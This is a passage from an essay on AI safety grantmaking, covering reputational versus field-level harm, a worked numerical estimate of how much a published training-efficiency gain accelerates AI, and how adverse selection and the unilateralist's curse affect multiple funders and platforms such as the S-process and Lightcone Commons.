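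Estimates of impact can't refute this last reason, because it isn't a claim about impact. Donors are entitled to decide what to put their names and money behind. That discretion becomes a problem for the field when one donor provides most of the money, because applicants may have nobody else to ask. Moskovitz agreed, and said he hoped other donors would take over the areas he was leaving. He also accepted Habryka's report that the decision had made people more cautious about what they said and did, an effect he hadn't intended. The missing list probably made this worse, since grantees who don't know where a boundary is will stay well away from it.

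Another participant pointed out that most of the past year's bad press had been about FTX and AI risk, not the areas Good Ventures was dropping. Moskovitz replied that having fewer targets would still reduce criticism, and Habryka answered that it would also reduce praise.

Some of the restrictions were temporary. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects. Moskovitz now also gives through Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

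Moskovitz's most troubling commitment may be his early investment in Anthropic, which a check for embarrassing associations would hardly have flagged in 2021. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report published as Anthropic went public in November. According to the report, Moskovitz, who had been a non-voting observer on the board, was distancing himself somewhat from the company and had written several posts worrying that Anthropic, and AI in general, was moving too fast for society to control.

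### What applicants learn to hide

Zvi Mowshowitz saw how applicants could adapt to such screening when he helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund give away $9.6 million in 2021. Afterwards he listed ways for an organisation to get more money, making clear that he was describing what worked, not what he wanted organisations to do. They included avoiding harms that evaluators would easily notice and staying away from people and activities that made evaluators uncomfortable. Evaluators often supported cheap projects that might not achieve much because they seemed very unlikely to hurt anyone. Mowshowitz thought that paying for nearly worthless work that looks right is itself harmful, because it teaches others to produce more of it. He accepted that the evaluators' discomfort did keep out some bad actors.

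The two researchers could follow his advice in a minute by deleting the sentence that says they will publish their scoring code. This would make their application look safer without changing their plan. An evaluator can make this less tempting by asking every applicant for the most serious objection to the project, and by treating a blank answer as worse than a frightening one with a sensible plan.

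### Telling harm to the field from embarrassment to the funder

An evaluator can start to separate harm to the field from embarrassment to the funder by imagining that nobody will ever identify the donor. If an evaluation organisation fakes its results, people will trust the next one less no matter who paid, so the harm falls on the field. But if a careful paper on digital minds annoys a donor's political allies, most of the trouble disappears when the donor is anonymous. The problem is then mainly embarrassment to the funder, and someone else can pay for the paper.

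If the donor had been anonymous, the Nya Dagbladet grant wouldn't have put AI safety in the headlines, but it would still have given $100,000 to an extremist outlet. An evaluator can reject such a grant without considering the field's reputation.

If she does think the field would suffer, she should say who would do what differently. A colleague can check or dispute a claim like "an adviser to the science minister would stop taking calls from safety groups", but not "this could look bad". She should also ask whether those people would be reacting to the grantee's conduct or to an idea that sounds strange. Unlike faked data, a strange idea can become acceptable over time. It was once odd to raise human extinction from AI with a politician, and many British lawmakers have since backed ControlAI's campaign about it.

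Embarrassment still does harm, especially if it leads a donor who supplies much of the field's money to give less. The evaluator's memo should list it separately, so that nobody mistakes it for a finding about the applicant. The fund should make the same distinction when it explains its decision to the applicant. An applicant who learns that a donor would rather not be associated with her subject can take the same proposal to another funder, but if she hears only that the fund had concerns about reputation, she may reasonably conclude that somebody has accused her of something.

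## Weighing possible harm against expected benefit in numbers

Evaluators can't put useful numbers on most of the harms described so far. For instance, nobody knows how many ministers' advisers will cancel a meeting after a scandal. Capabilities acceleration is a little easier to quantify, because researchers have estimated how fast AI is improving, and evaluators can use those estimates to convert a technical gain into days of AI progress.

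Suppose a researcher asks for $200,000 to develop a training method that makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In her pilot, the method also made training 1% more efficient. She plans to publish the method, so a company could use it to build an equally capable model with slightly less computing power.

### Converting 1% into days

The evaluator first needs to know how fast training is becoming more efficient anyway. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, to see how much ability extra computing power buys. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms:

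ability = k · ln(training computing power) + b

Here k is the return on computing power, and b rises as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues put k at 0.168 and found that b rises by 0.297 a year. The computing power behind a given level of ability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. At that rate, the time saved by a 1% gain is:

ln(1.01) / ln(6) ≈ 0.0056 years ≈ 2 days

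The formula uses logarithms because improvements multiply. About 180 successive gains of 1% make training six times as efficient, so each is worth 1/180 of a year.

Every input to the example is an assumption, including the one with a published source:

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in training efficiency | 1% | invented, though a pilot could measure it |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | sixfold | central estimate of Ho and colleagues |
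| When others would find the method | never | invented, and probably wrong |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe from one more year of preparation | 2 percentage points | invented |
| Fall in that chance from the grant's safety benefit | 0.02 percentage points | the applicant's claim, also invented |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got estimates ranging from no progress to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, while an earlier paper gives about threefold for 2012 to 2023. This uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because the time a gain saves depends on the logarithm of the annual growth factor. A 1% efficiency gain equals 3.3 days of progress if efficiency triples every year and 0.9 days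 if it grows sixtyfold.

Two days is probably too high in one respect, because companies also improve their models by using more computing power. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, better algorithms account for only a little over half of yearly progress at the frontier. A 1% gain saves about one day when measured against the combined pace.

The evaluator should also ask what size of model the researcher tested. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains (measured in logarithms, at 2023 levels of computing power) to the switch from an older design to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Such gains grow with scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses one estimate that training became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that only a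 factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. A method that saves 1% on an academic's small model might therefore save nothing, or 5%, at a frontier company.

Progress may also have sped up since these estimates were made. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make in predicting unseen code, measured before the later stages of training, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If efficiency were also growing seven times faster, the researcher's method would save about seven hours. But the error also depends on computing power, and as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what makes them useful. Faster progress wouldn't necessarily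 make the method less harmful, since there would be less time to prepare and each remaining day would matter more.

The release of ChatGPT provides a rough check on the two-day estimate. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives estimates of one to sixteen weeks for how much that release accelerated AI, so the new method would have 2% to 29% of ChatGPT's effect. The upper figure is hard to believe, so either ChatGPT had a larger effect than the lowest estimate, or two days is too long for a 1% gain.

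### If someone else would have found it

If another group would have published the same method six months later, the grant makes training more efficient only during those six months. It brings dangerous AI forward only if that AI arrives in that period. If the AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next five years, the chance of that is 10%, and the expected acceleration falls from two days to about five hours.

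The AI safety company Conjecture argues against this sort of reassurance in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback. It says that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, so an idea that looks obvious to one researcher may not occur to the others for years. It also argues that AI progress is roughly exponential for long stretches, so a small push early on makes a large difference later.

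The second argument doesn't work as it stands. On a steady exponential, a 1% push makes the gap in ability grow over time, but the curve still reaches any given level just two days early. The gap in time grows only if better AI also speeds up AI research, which it now does to some extent. Suppose (another invented figure) that training 1% more efficiently makes research 0.5% faster. The companies would then gain almost a day in six months, and they would keep it after the other group published. If nobody else ever found the method, the same effect would add about nine days over five years, and the original two days would be a serious underestimate.

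In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares adds that replaceability depends on the kind of work. In mainstream research, somebody else will often have the same idea within a few months or years. Unusual research is less likely to speed up AI, but could speed it up a lot if it does. He advises both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

### Comparing the harm with the benefit

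If a year of extra preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, losing two days raises it by 2/365 × 2, or about 0.011 points (roughly one chance in 9,000). The applicant claims that her method will make dangerous behaviour easier to catch and so lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 points. On these figures, the net benefit is 0.009 points, so the grant is worth making.

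The result is not robust to changes in its inputs. The next table shows the net benefit, in percentage points, when one input at a time changes by a factor of ten.

| Input | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in training efficiency | +0.019 | −0.086 |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | not meaningful, since efficiency would be falling | +0.015 |
| Chance that nobody else finds the method in time | +0.019 | not possible |
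| Value of an extra year | +0.019 | −0.091 |
| Claimed safety benefit | −0.009 | +0.189 |

Three of these changes make the grant net-negative. A pilot can measure the efficiency gain reasonably well, but the value of a year and the safety benefit are guesses, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The evaluator can avoid guessing the value of a year by asking what safety researchers would have done with the two days. Philanthropists are spending more than $1 billion on AI safety this year, so two days of their grantees' work comes to about $5.6 million. To make up for the lost time, the $200,000 grant has to do as much good as $5.6 million of ordinary grants, or 28 times as much per dollar. If someone else would have found the method in six months, and the feedback on research is negligible, the grant needs to be only about three times as good. Both multiples are too low because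 they leave out what companies and governments would have done with the time. Even so, an applicant who says her project is three times as good as the average may well be right, but she would need strong evidence to claim 28 times.

A common defence of capabilities research is that it advances safety more than it advances capabilities. Soares rejects this defence because saving researcher-years on safety may not make up for losing calendar time. In his toy model, one part of the safety problem takes 900 researcher-years that can be divided among many people, and another takes 25 years in sequence because each idea builds on the last. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, finishing all 900 researcher-years isn't worth losing two calendar years, because that leaves only 24 years for the part that needs 25. He thinks theoretical work is mostly sequential, while studying the behaviour of existing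 models is easier to divide. Anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on testing and monitoring, as many researchers now do, has less reason to worry about losing two days.

### When earlier progress might not hurt

All of this assumes that losing preparation time is bad. It may not be, because some years are much more useful than others. As Christiano argued, researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. If a grant makes all later progress arrive two days sooner without changing its pace, researchers lose two days with the current generation of models but have just as long with each later one.

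Accelerating capabilities might have done little harm in 2017 or 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about the risks from such weak models. But he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the view that past acceleration did little harm serves his interests, though the call to slow down now doesn't obviously help his business. If he is right, a funder can't defend a grant in 2026 on the grounds that similar work did little harm ten years ago.

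Extra time also helps only if somebody will use it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes situations ranging from strong international cooperation, with ten years for safety work, to a leading company having only its own lead of two to nine months. Two days is negligible over ten years but is 3% of two months. In Plan D, where a small team inside a company has little support, even a full extra year might achieve less than two points.

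Another argument concerns overhangs, which are abilities within reach that nobody has yet used. Christiano's warning about slower and then more abrupt progress was one such argument. He expected this effect to cancel most of the benefit of delay. He preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because companies would then have less room to scale up suddenly afterwards.

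OpenAI's recent progress may be an example. Forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that its models' predictions improved sharply this year because two years of research took effect at once, after OpenAI had long failed to scale up the first stage of training. If so, the stall delayed the progress without preventing it, and the jump was harder to prepare for. gw presents this as a guess.

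Conjecture answers that nobody can use up an overhang without discovering new capabilities, which is itself acceleration. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model reason step by step. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about it for years before it became widely known and companies began training models to do it. Conjecture thinks the delay slowed progress considerably. Neither side's argument matters much for a method that makes training 1% cheaper, because a company that finds it late gains only 1%. An evaluator should take overhangs more seriously when an applicant wants to publish a trick that would suddenly make existing models much more capable.

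Some people argue that delaying superintelligence causes deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. By that count, arriving two days sooner would save about 345,000 lives. But if it also raised the chance of everyone's death by 0.011 percentage points, it would cause roughly 900,000 deaths in expectation, more than it prevented. If a year of preparation lowers the risk by less than about three-quarters of a percentage point, however, skipping that year would save more of the people alive today.

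Bostrom's own model gives a similar result. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, or two percentage points in the first year, the best policy is to wait about eight months and then launch. With a 3% yearly discount on the future, the best wait is 2.6 years. The model gives everyone a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, more than three times the rate implied by 170,000 deaths a day, so it exaggerates the losses from a short wait. It also counts only people already alive. Many AI safety funders care at least as much about future generations, who would lose nothing important if AI arrived two days late but would never exist if it killed everyone.

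Bostrom thinks the best course would often be to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. That would make the researcher's method useful, provided somebody could enforce the pause. Soares doubts that anyone could, because several groups would reach the same point at about the same time, security is poor, and excited developers would talk themselves into continuing.

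*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds the risk of extinction from other causes, which people still face while they wait for safer AI. It concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be rational for humanity as a whole. It also suggests that selfish developers who value their own survival would accept even higher risks, so a technique that makes AI somewhat safer might persuade them to deploy it sooner. Funding such a technique could therefore do harm even if it had no effect on capabilities.

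### A hundred grants at once

A funder could accept all of this and still decide not to check each application for harm. In the 2023 discussion of Linch's rejected applications, Austin Chen thought that funding projects to protect the long-term future was more like investing in very young companies than choosing a class at Harvard. Harvard needs consistently good students, while an early investor mostly needs to avoid missing the next Facebook, even if 99 other investments fail. Chen admitted that impact is much harder to measure than profit.

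Jeff Kaufman objected that a bad grant, unlike a bad investment, can lose more than the money put into it. Chen accepted the difference but wasn't sure it deserved much weight. He said this depended on how the good and bad outcomes were distributed, and he made up two sets of 100 projects to illustrate.

| | Mostly harmless | Sometimes disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| Very good projects | one worth +1000 | two worth +1000 each |
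| Harmful projects | four worth −100 each | three worth −1000 each |
| Projects with no effect | 95 | 95 |
| Total if the funder accepts everything | +600 | −1000 |
| Total with a screen | +420 | +400 |

The last row is for a screen that stops 80% of the harmful projects and, by mistake, half of the good ones. It loses 180 points in the mostly harmless world and gains 1,400 in the disastrous one. Because it removes 80% of the total harm and 50% of the total good, it helps whenever the harm is more than 62.5% of the good. The harm is 40% of the good in the mostly harmless world and 150% in the disastrous one.

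The average of +420 also combines two very different outcomes for the funder. Half the time, the screen lets the one great project through and the total is about +920. The other half, the screen rejects that project, the total is slightly below zero, and the funder will probably never find out that the project was great.

A better screen could satisfy both Chen and Kaufman. In the mostly harmless world, a screen that still stops 80% of the harm is worth using if it rejects fewer than 32% of the good projects. Calling an applicant's former colleague might achieve that, but routinely rejecting anything odd won't. Automating the screen won't necessarily help. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) introduced an AI tool for evaluating grants that Nottingham had built with Chen and another colleague. A commenter tried it on an applicant he knew and found that it had marked the project down for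 giving no information about the team, although there was plenty.

### Which world funders are in

Chen believed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often don't look good at first. Two years later, in the discussion of the AI tool, he still thought that losses from funding what others had rejected were negligible compared with the benefits of growing the field. He said he wasn't very confident, and he listed long and unclear feedback loops among the field's bigger problems. Those feedback loops make his view hard to test, because harm from an idea or an organisation can take years to appear and may never be traced to a grant.

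The historical record doesn't settle the question either. In Chen's first example, changing one project's value from +1000 to −1000 would lower the total from +600 to −1400. An evaluator could agree with everyone about the other 99 projects and still not know whether the total was positive or negative. Real portfolios have the same weakness, because people often disagree about whether the grants with the largest effects did more good or harm, as with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

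There is better evidence about which grants carry serious risk. Linch says that the Long-Term Future Fund rejected most applications because the likely results didn't justify the expense, so serious danger was not the usual reason for rejection. The commenter who tried Chen's tool thought that paying one person to do one project rarely carries much downside, but that putting that person in charge of an organisation might. He would worry more about large grants, applicants who had been around for a while and risky projects.

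This suggests that most small grants for individuals belong in the mostly harmless world, where heavy screening loses more than it saves. New organisations and published training methods are closer to the disastrous world. Grant size alone is a poor guide to possible harm, since anyone can copy a published method for free. The researcher is asking for only $200,000, but two days of acceleration is a large harm for a grant of that size.

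### What funders say they will tolerate

EA Funds roughly agrees with Chen. It wants its new Transformative AI Fund to be "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", and expects most grants to return little or nothing while an occasional big success makes up for the rest. The launch announcement doesn't explain how the fund will check for harm, but the fund plans to keep most grants below $150,000 and make hardly any above $300,000, which limits how quickly it could build up a harmful organisation.

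Tolerance of failure is a good policy for the 95 projects with no effect, but not for the three or four harmful ones. A fund that describes itself as tolerant of failure should tell its donors whether that includes projects that do harm as well as those that have no effect.

ARM Fund, which also bets on rare large successes, does draw this distinction. It tries to reject grants with a high enough probability of serious harm, but doesn't say what probability is high enough. Its two examples are work that would significantly speed up AI and work that companies could use to make dangerous AI look safe.

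Conjecture is not a funder, but a funder that adopted its standard would have a much stricter policy. Conjecture thinks the case for any work that advances capabilities should be overwhelming, because money and prestige already encourage people to find arguments for such work and one group can go ahead without asking anyone else. It also worries that small accelerations add up if every researcher makes the same excuse. About 180 grants like the one in the example would bring AI forward by a year.

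A funder who applied this standard to every conceivable side effect would find very little to fund. Soares, who is at least as worried about acceleration, is less strict. He would like more people to do certain kinds of theoretical research that might also advance capabilities, as long as they don't publish anything especially likely to bring dangerous AI closer. The strict standard makes more sense for projects with a measurable effect on training, where even a small gain requires a large benefit to offset it.

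### Why overestimated benefits get through

If a funder approves every grant whose estimated benefit exceeds its estimated harm, the approved grants will, on average, turn out worse than estimated. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the projects the funder selects rank highly partly because they are good and partly because someone overestimated them. This happens even within a single fund, and it can be worse when several funders consider the same applicant.

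If both the true benefits and the errors follow bell curves, and the average application does roughly no good, the correction is simple:

expected benefit = estimated benefit × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true benefits across applications, and E is the variance of the evaluator's errors. If the two are equal, she should halve every estimate. If her typical error is three times as large as the typical difference between projects, she should divide them by ten. Chen could fairly object that a few projects are enormously better than the rest, in which case a very high estimate is more likely to be right and needs less correction. That would help applicants with unusually strong evidence more than those who make an extraordinary claim on ordinary evidence.

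Evaluators reject projects that look dangerous, so the ones they approve include many whose danger they underestimated. Because selection also favors projects whose benefits they overestimated, an approved grant is likely to be both less useful and more harmful than it looked.

Applicants' errors also tend to favor their own work. A commenter on Soares's note observed that most of the ways research might help with alignment lie in the future, so a clever person can argue for almost any conclusion, and people want to conclude that their own work does good. Estimates of the efficiency gain are much less open to this bias, because anyone can train a model with and without the method and measure the difference within weeks. The safety benefit may stay unmeasured for as long as the applicant needs funding.

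If the evaluator halves the researcher's claimed benefit from 0.02 points to 0.01, it falls slightly below the estimated harm of 0.011. The grant no longer looks worth making, although nobody has learned anything new about the project. The evaluator could reject it, but she might first ask whether the monitoring works without the change that makes training cheaper. If it does, the researcher can publish the monitoring without that change.

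## Deciding when several funders see the same applicant

If the evaluator turns down the researcher with the monitoring method, the researcher can send the same proposal to half a dozen other funders. One of them may accept it because its staff see a benefit that the evaluator missed, or because they don't notice the harm.

### Who is still looking for money

Adverse selection means that the applicants still seeking money tend to be those whom informed funders have turned down. Applicants with strong projects usually get money from one of the first funds they approach and stop applying, while those with weak projects keep applying. A donor who starts giving this year could therefore see mostly weak projects even if most projects are good.

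Linch wrote his account of rejected applications partly for new donors, because other funders had later paid for many of the projects in it. In the clearest case, a colleague at the Long-Term Future Fund talked to donors who had backed projects because they were confident the fund would approve them and thought they could pay sooner than the fund could. The fund had already rejected several of those projects, and the colleague doubted that some of the others would have passed. The donors could have learned about the rejections with one email to the fund.

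A new funder usually can't tell whether earlier funders never saw a project, rejected it for good reasons, rejected it for bad ones, or simply don't fund that kind of work. A commenter asked what share of rejections fell into groups like these, but nobody offered figures. Linch thought it risky to assume adverse selection everywhere, because funding in this area is far from efficient. How the funder heard about the project can help her judge. A project that everybody in the community knows about has probably applied elsewhere, while one she heard about from a private contact is less likely to have.

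A related problem is the winner's curse, in which whoever values something most tends to have overestimated it. When oil companies bid for drilling rights, for example, the winner is often the company whose geologists were too hopeful. Funders don't usually bid against each other, but if only one of them wants to pay for a project, it is the one with the highest estimate of the project's value. If the project is harmless, only that funder bears the loss.

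### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which scientists accidentally make an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for the group, so the group takes harmful actions too often, even if all its members mean well.

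Suppose a project is worth −1 on some scale. Each funder's estimate of its value has an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the errors are independent, and each funder pays if its estimate is above zero. A funder then approves the project only if it errs upwards by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of n funders approves is:

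1 − 0.841ⁿ

That comes to 58% for five funders and 82% for ten, although no single funder is any worse at judging projects. On average, the most optimistic of the five rates the project at +0.16, and the most optimistic of the ten rates it at +0.54.

In practice, AI safety funders make correlated errors because they read the same forum posts and call the same experts. If half the variance of each funder's error is shared, the chance that at least one approves the project falls to 41% with five funders and 54% with ten. If they share the whole error, they behave like one funder, so the chance is 16% however many there are.

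But shared errors make it more likely that every funder rejects a good project. If a project is worth +1, the chance that five funders with independent errors all turn it down is about one in 10,000. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the chance is about one in 67.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can talk and pool their evidence. If they can't talk, each can reason that her decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead. In that case she is probably the most optimistic of the group, so she should require a higher estimate before acting. Or they can accept a common rule, such as a majority vote. The next table applies several rules to five funders with independent errors.

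| Rule | Chance of funding a project worth −1 | Chance of funding a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the five can fund it, with an estimate above 0 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any of the five can fund it, with an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Five funders who each raise the bar to 0.83 approve the bad project no more often than a single funder would, and they miss far fewer good ones. Having several funders is therefore an advantage, provided they take account of each other. The last row shows the opposite curse, where any one funder can block a project, so the most pessimistic funder decides and 58% of the good projects fail.

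All three remedies have drawbacks in grantmaking. Discussion takes time, some of the evidence is confidential, and funders who have talked no longer make independent judgements. A funder can't raise her bar by the right amount without guessing how many others are considering the project and whether they are raising theirs. If only the careful funders raise their bars, the careless ones decide whether the project gets funded. A vote is fairer, but somebody has to decide who can vote and whether Coefficient Giving's vote counts the same as that of a donor with $100,000.

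Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also conceded that universal conformity might not have served people well in the past. Much of what is now considered progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. The argument for restraint is strongest where one funder's mistake could seriously harm other people. If the worst a project can do is fail, the funder only needs to correct for its own optimism.

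### When one enthusiast is enough

The S-process lets one keen evaluator get a project funded. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described it, the software cycles through the evaluators, directing money to the applicants each values most. The evaluators then discuss the results and revise their valuations. An evaluator who dislikes a project can withhold her own share of the money, but her low rating doesn't cancel a colleague's high one. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder, rates the evaluators in a similar way and can adjust the final amounts.

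The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that this is deliberate, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Twelve evaluators recommended $34.3 million that year. They recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), most of it conditional on matching donations. About 97% of MIRI's amount came from the three evaluators in one specialised track. The software also simulates an evaluator whose ratings are the average of everyone's. This simulated evaluator gave MIRI nothing, and directed only about a tenth of the year's money.

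An evaluator who objects to a recommendation can disown it publicly, and the fund marks it with an asterisk. Two of nearly 90 recommendations in 2025 had an asterisk. The company Ovelle Bio was to get $667,000 although at least two evaluators had disowned the grant. The averaged evaluator supplied $108,000 of that, so the group's average rating was still fairly high. Other donors can at least see from the asterisk that someone who studied the application objected, but they can't see why.

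Funders can also coordinate to avoid paying twice. Tallinn was the largest funder of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose 2023 round ran at the same time as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's and attracted similar applicants. The fund therefore let Lightspeed set its grant amounts first, then used those amounts in its own calculation.

### Lightcone Commons and the missing veto

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka opened in July 2026, uses the same basic method. If one funder wants a project to have up to $100,000 and another wants it to have up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second pays the remaining $50,000. A funder who thinks the project is harmful can argue against it but can't block the others' grants. Habryka can refuse to send a grant through the platform's own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the applicant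 directly.

Habryka wants people with very different views to criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of whatever they both like. He gave more pointed reasons in Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation from before the launch. He thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers had become too risk-averse and too opinionated about what evaluators could support. He said they had blocked all "speculation grants" (the fund's fast early payments) to advocacy groups when about 25 groups were already expecting the money. He guessed that this held up $3 million to $10 million.

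He also objected to a rule that he said permanently banned anyone who appeared to advocate violence, even through a fictional character in a joke. He thought such rules frightened people into silence and encouraged political attacks. He expected Anthropic employees to discover that their advisers were withholding grants to avoid angering another funder.

This is one side of a dispute, and Chen warns that AI edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant. If the organisers did block advocacy groups, that was a change from the previous round, when Encode, an advocacy group, received a $234,000 speculation grant. It would also have been a serious obstacle, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, although evaluators can add applications that don't have one.

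Nobody in the forum discussion of the launch objected to the lack of a veto. The table suggests that giving each of five funders a veto would stop more than half of the good projects, which supports Habryka on this point. But Lightcone Commons tentatively listed eight funders for its first round, and it is worrying that if their errors were independent, at least one would fund the project worth −1 about 75% of the time. Any of the eight could already have funded it alone, but without Lightcone Commons fewer of them would have heard of it.

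The platform gives them a way to correct for this. Funders can see nearly all the evaluations before committing any money. When one of them changes an allocation, the others can respond, and the round closes only when each has approved their own final list. A funder can therefore learn, before paying, that seven others have read about the same project and left it out. That gives her the information she needs to raise her bar, though she decides whether to do so.

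Other features of Lightcone Commons make the correction harder. Funders can give people they choose a budget for immediate grants, and if the funder doesn't ask for a review, the money can go out before anyone else has commented. If a later round supports the same project, the first money from that round refills the grantor's budget. Grantors who choose badly therefore run out of money sooner, but only after they have funded the bad projects.

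Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders route through them. They earn nothing directly for talking a colleague out of a mistake, although a reputation for good criticism may bring them more money to direct. By the time an evaluator opens an application, the platform's staff have already given it several ratings of one to five stars. These ratings save time but could lead every evaluator to make the same mistake. One commenter reasonably asked whether staff preferences would steer the money.

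Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants by mid-November. Any harm from them will take longer to appear.

### Public comments and quick decisions

Another new platform, grantmaking.ai, makes most of the process public. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), the donor Anton Makiievskyi offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with three reviewers and mostly public applications. Anyone could comment, and the best commenters would decide how to give away $100,000 of the money. Applicants agreed to update their pages if they got money elsewhere during the round, so another donor could check whether a project still needed funding.

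Public comments could reduce adverse selection, because a new donor can see what experienced people think. They could also make everyone's errors more alike. One commenter expected reviewers to anchor on the first few comments or on well-known names, and suggested collecting their views privately before showing them the discussion. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for that round. That seems like a mistake to me, since hiding the first scores would take little effort and show how often the discussion changed anyone's mind.

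Negative comments are a harder problem. When someone commenting on *We're building grantmaking.ai* asked how thoroughly the team had analysed the project's possible downsides, a team member answered that poor reviews might get net-negative projects funded, public criticism might hurt people, and applicants might turn the site into a popularity contest. The team hadn't decided how to handle criticism, but one option was to show it only to verified funders. If critics stay silent because their names are public, a dangerous project's page could be full of endorsements and have no warnings. The later announcement offered funders access to private comments, which partly addresses this problem.

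Austin Chen, who advises grantmaking.ai, thinks adverse selection matters less than these procedures suggest. In 2023 he told Linch that the examples had persuaded him to check with other funders a bit more often, but he doubted that Manifund should devote significant resources to the problem. Manifund had asked the Long-Term Future Fund or Lightspeed about two of its roughly 20 grants. He thought checks were worthwhile only for grants above about $50,000, because each one delays the applicant and interrupts another grantmaker, and the funder has to wait for the slowest reply. A fund that works in rounds can send a list of 40 names at once, but Manifund decides continuously.

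Chen's reasons for tolerating bad grants, given in the discussion of portfolios, apply here too. Manifund's average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, well below his threshold, so most would have gone ahead unchecked. That is sensible for a student's living expenses, but a dollar threshold would also let through the researcher's training method if she needed only $20,000 to develop it. Chen also worries about delay. As a partial solution, he suggests that a funder tell the others it will approve the grant in 48 hours unless somebody objects.

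### What to tell another funder

Scott Alexander, a blogger who also gives grants, asked Linch why grantmakers didn't have a private channel where they could ask each other about an applicant. Linch said they were building something like it. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information semi-systematically for about a year, but data protection and general sensitivity made that hard for most applications. Universities, governments and rich individuals would mostly stay outside any such arrangement, so a rejected applicant could still find a funder who didn't know about the rejection.

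Linch wouldn't tell another funder that a proposal had fallen short of his fund's standard. He also wouldn't pass on his opinion of an applicant's earlier work if the other funder could read it and was competent to judge it. He wouldn't share anything an applicant had told him in confidence, such as that a death in the family had stopped a project.

He would tell other funders about an earlier grant, unless the fund had promised secrecy, and give them his judgement of any work that only his fund had seen. If another funder didn't know the field, he would also pass on a specialist's view that supposedly new work was routine. If he had concerns about an applicant's character, he would share the evidence if his sources consented, and otherwise only his conclusion. He doubted that other funders had much time or skill for investigating, and said he wouldn't be too surprised to learn that he had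 once funded someone whose weaknesses a specialist would have spotted.

One commenter thought most of this was unfair to applicants. Linch had said that publishing reasons for rejection could expose private information, look like punching down, and give too much weight to subjective opinions. The commenter replied that these objections apply just as much to private warnings, and that giving subjective opinions too much weight is arguably worse when they spread in private. The commenter thought funders should announce proven plagiarism publicly, report openly when a large grant has achieved nothing, and drop most other complaints so that the next funder makes up its own mind. The commenter allowed a few exceptions, including for people who had repeatedly failed to deliver.

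I think the commenter is right about matters of taste but wrong about some warnings of harm. A former colleague may report serious misconduct only if the report isn't published, and the next funder still needs to know about it. But a secret warning can be false, and an applicant with three unexplained rejections may never learn that all three came from one person's misunderstanding.

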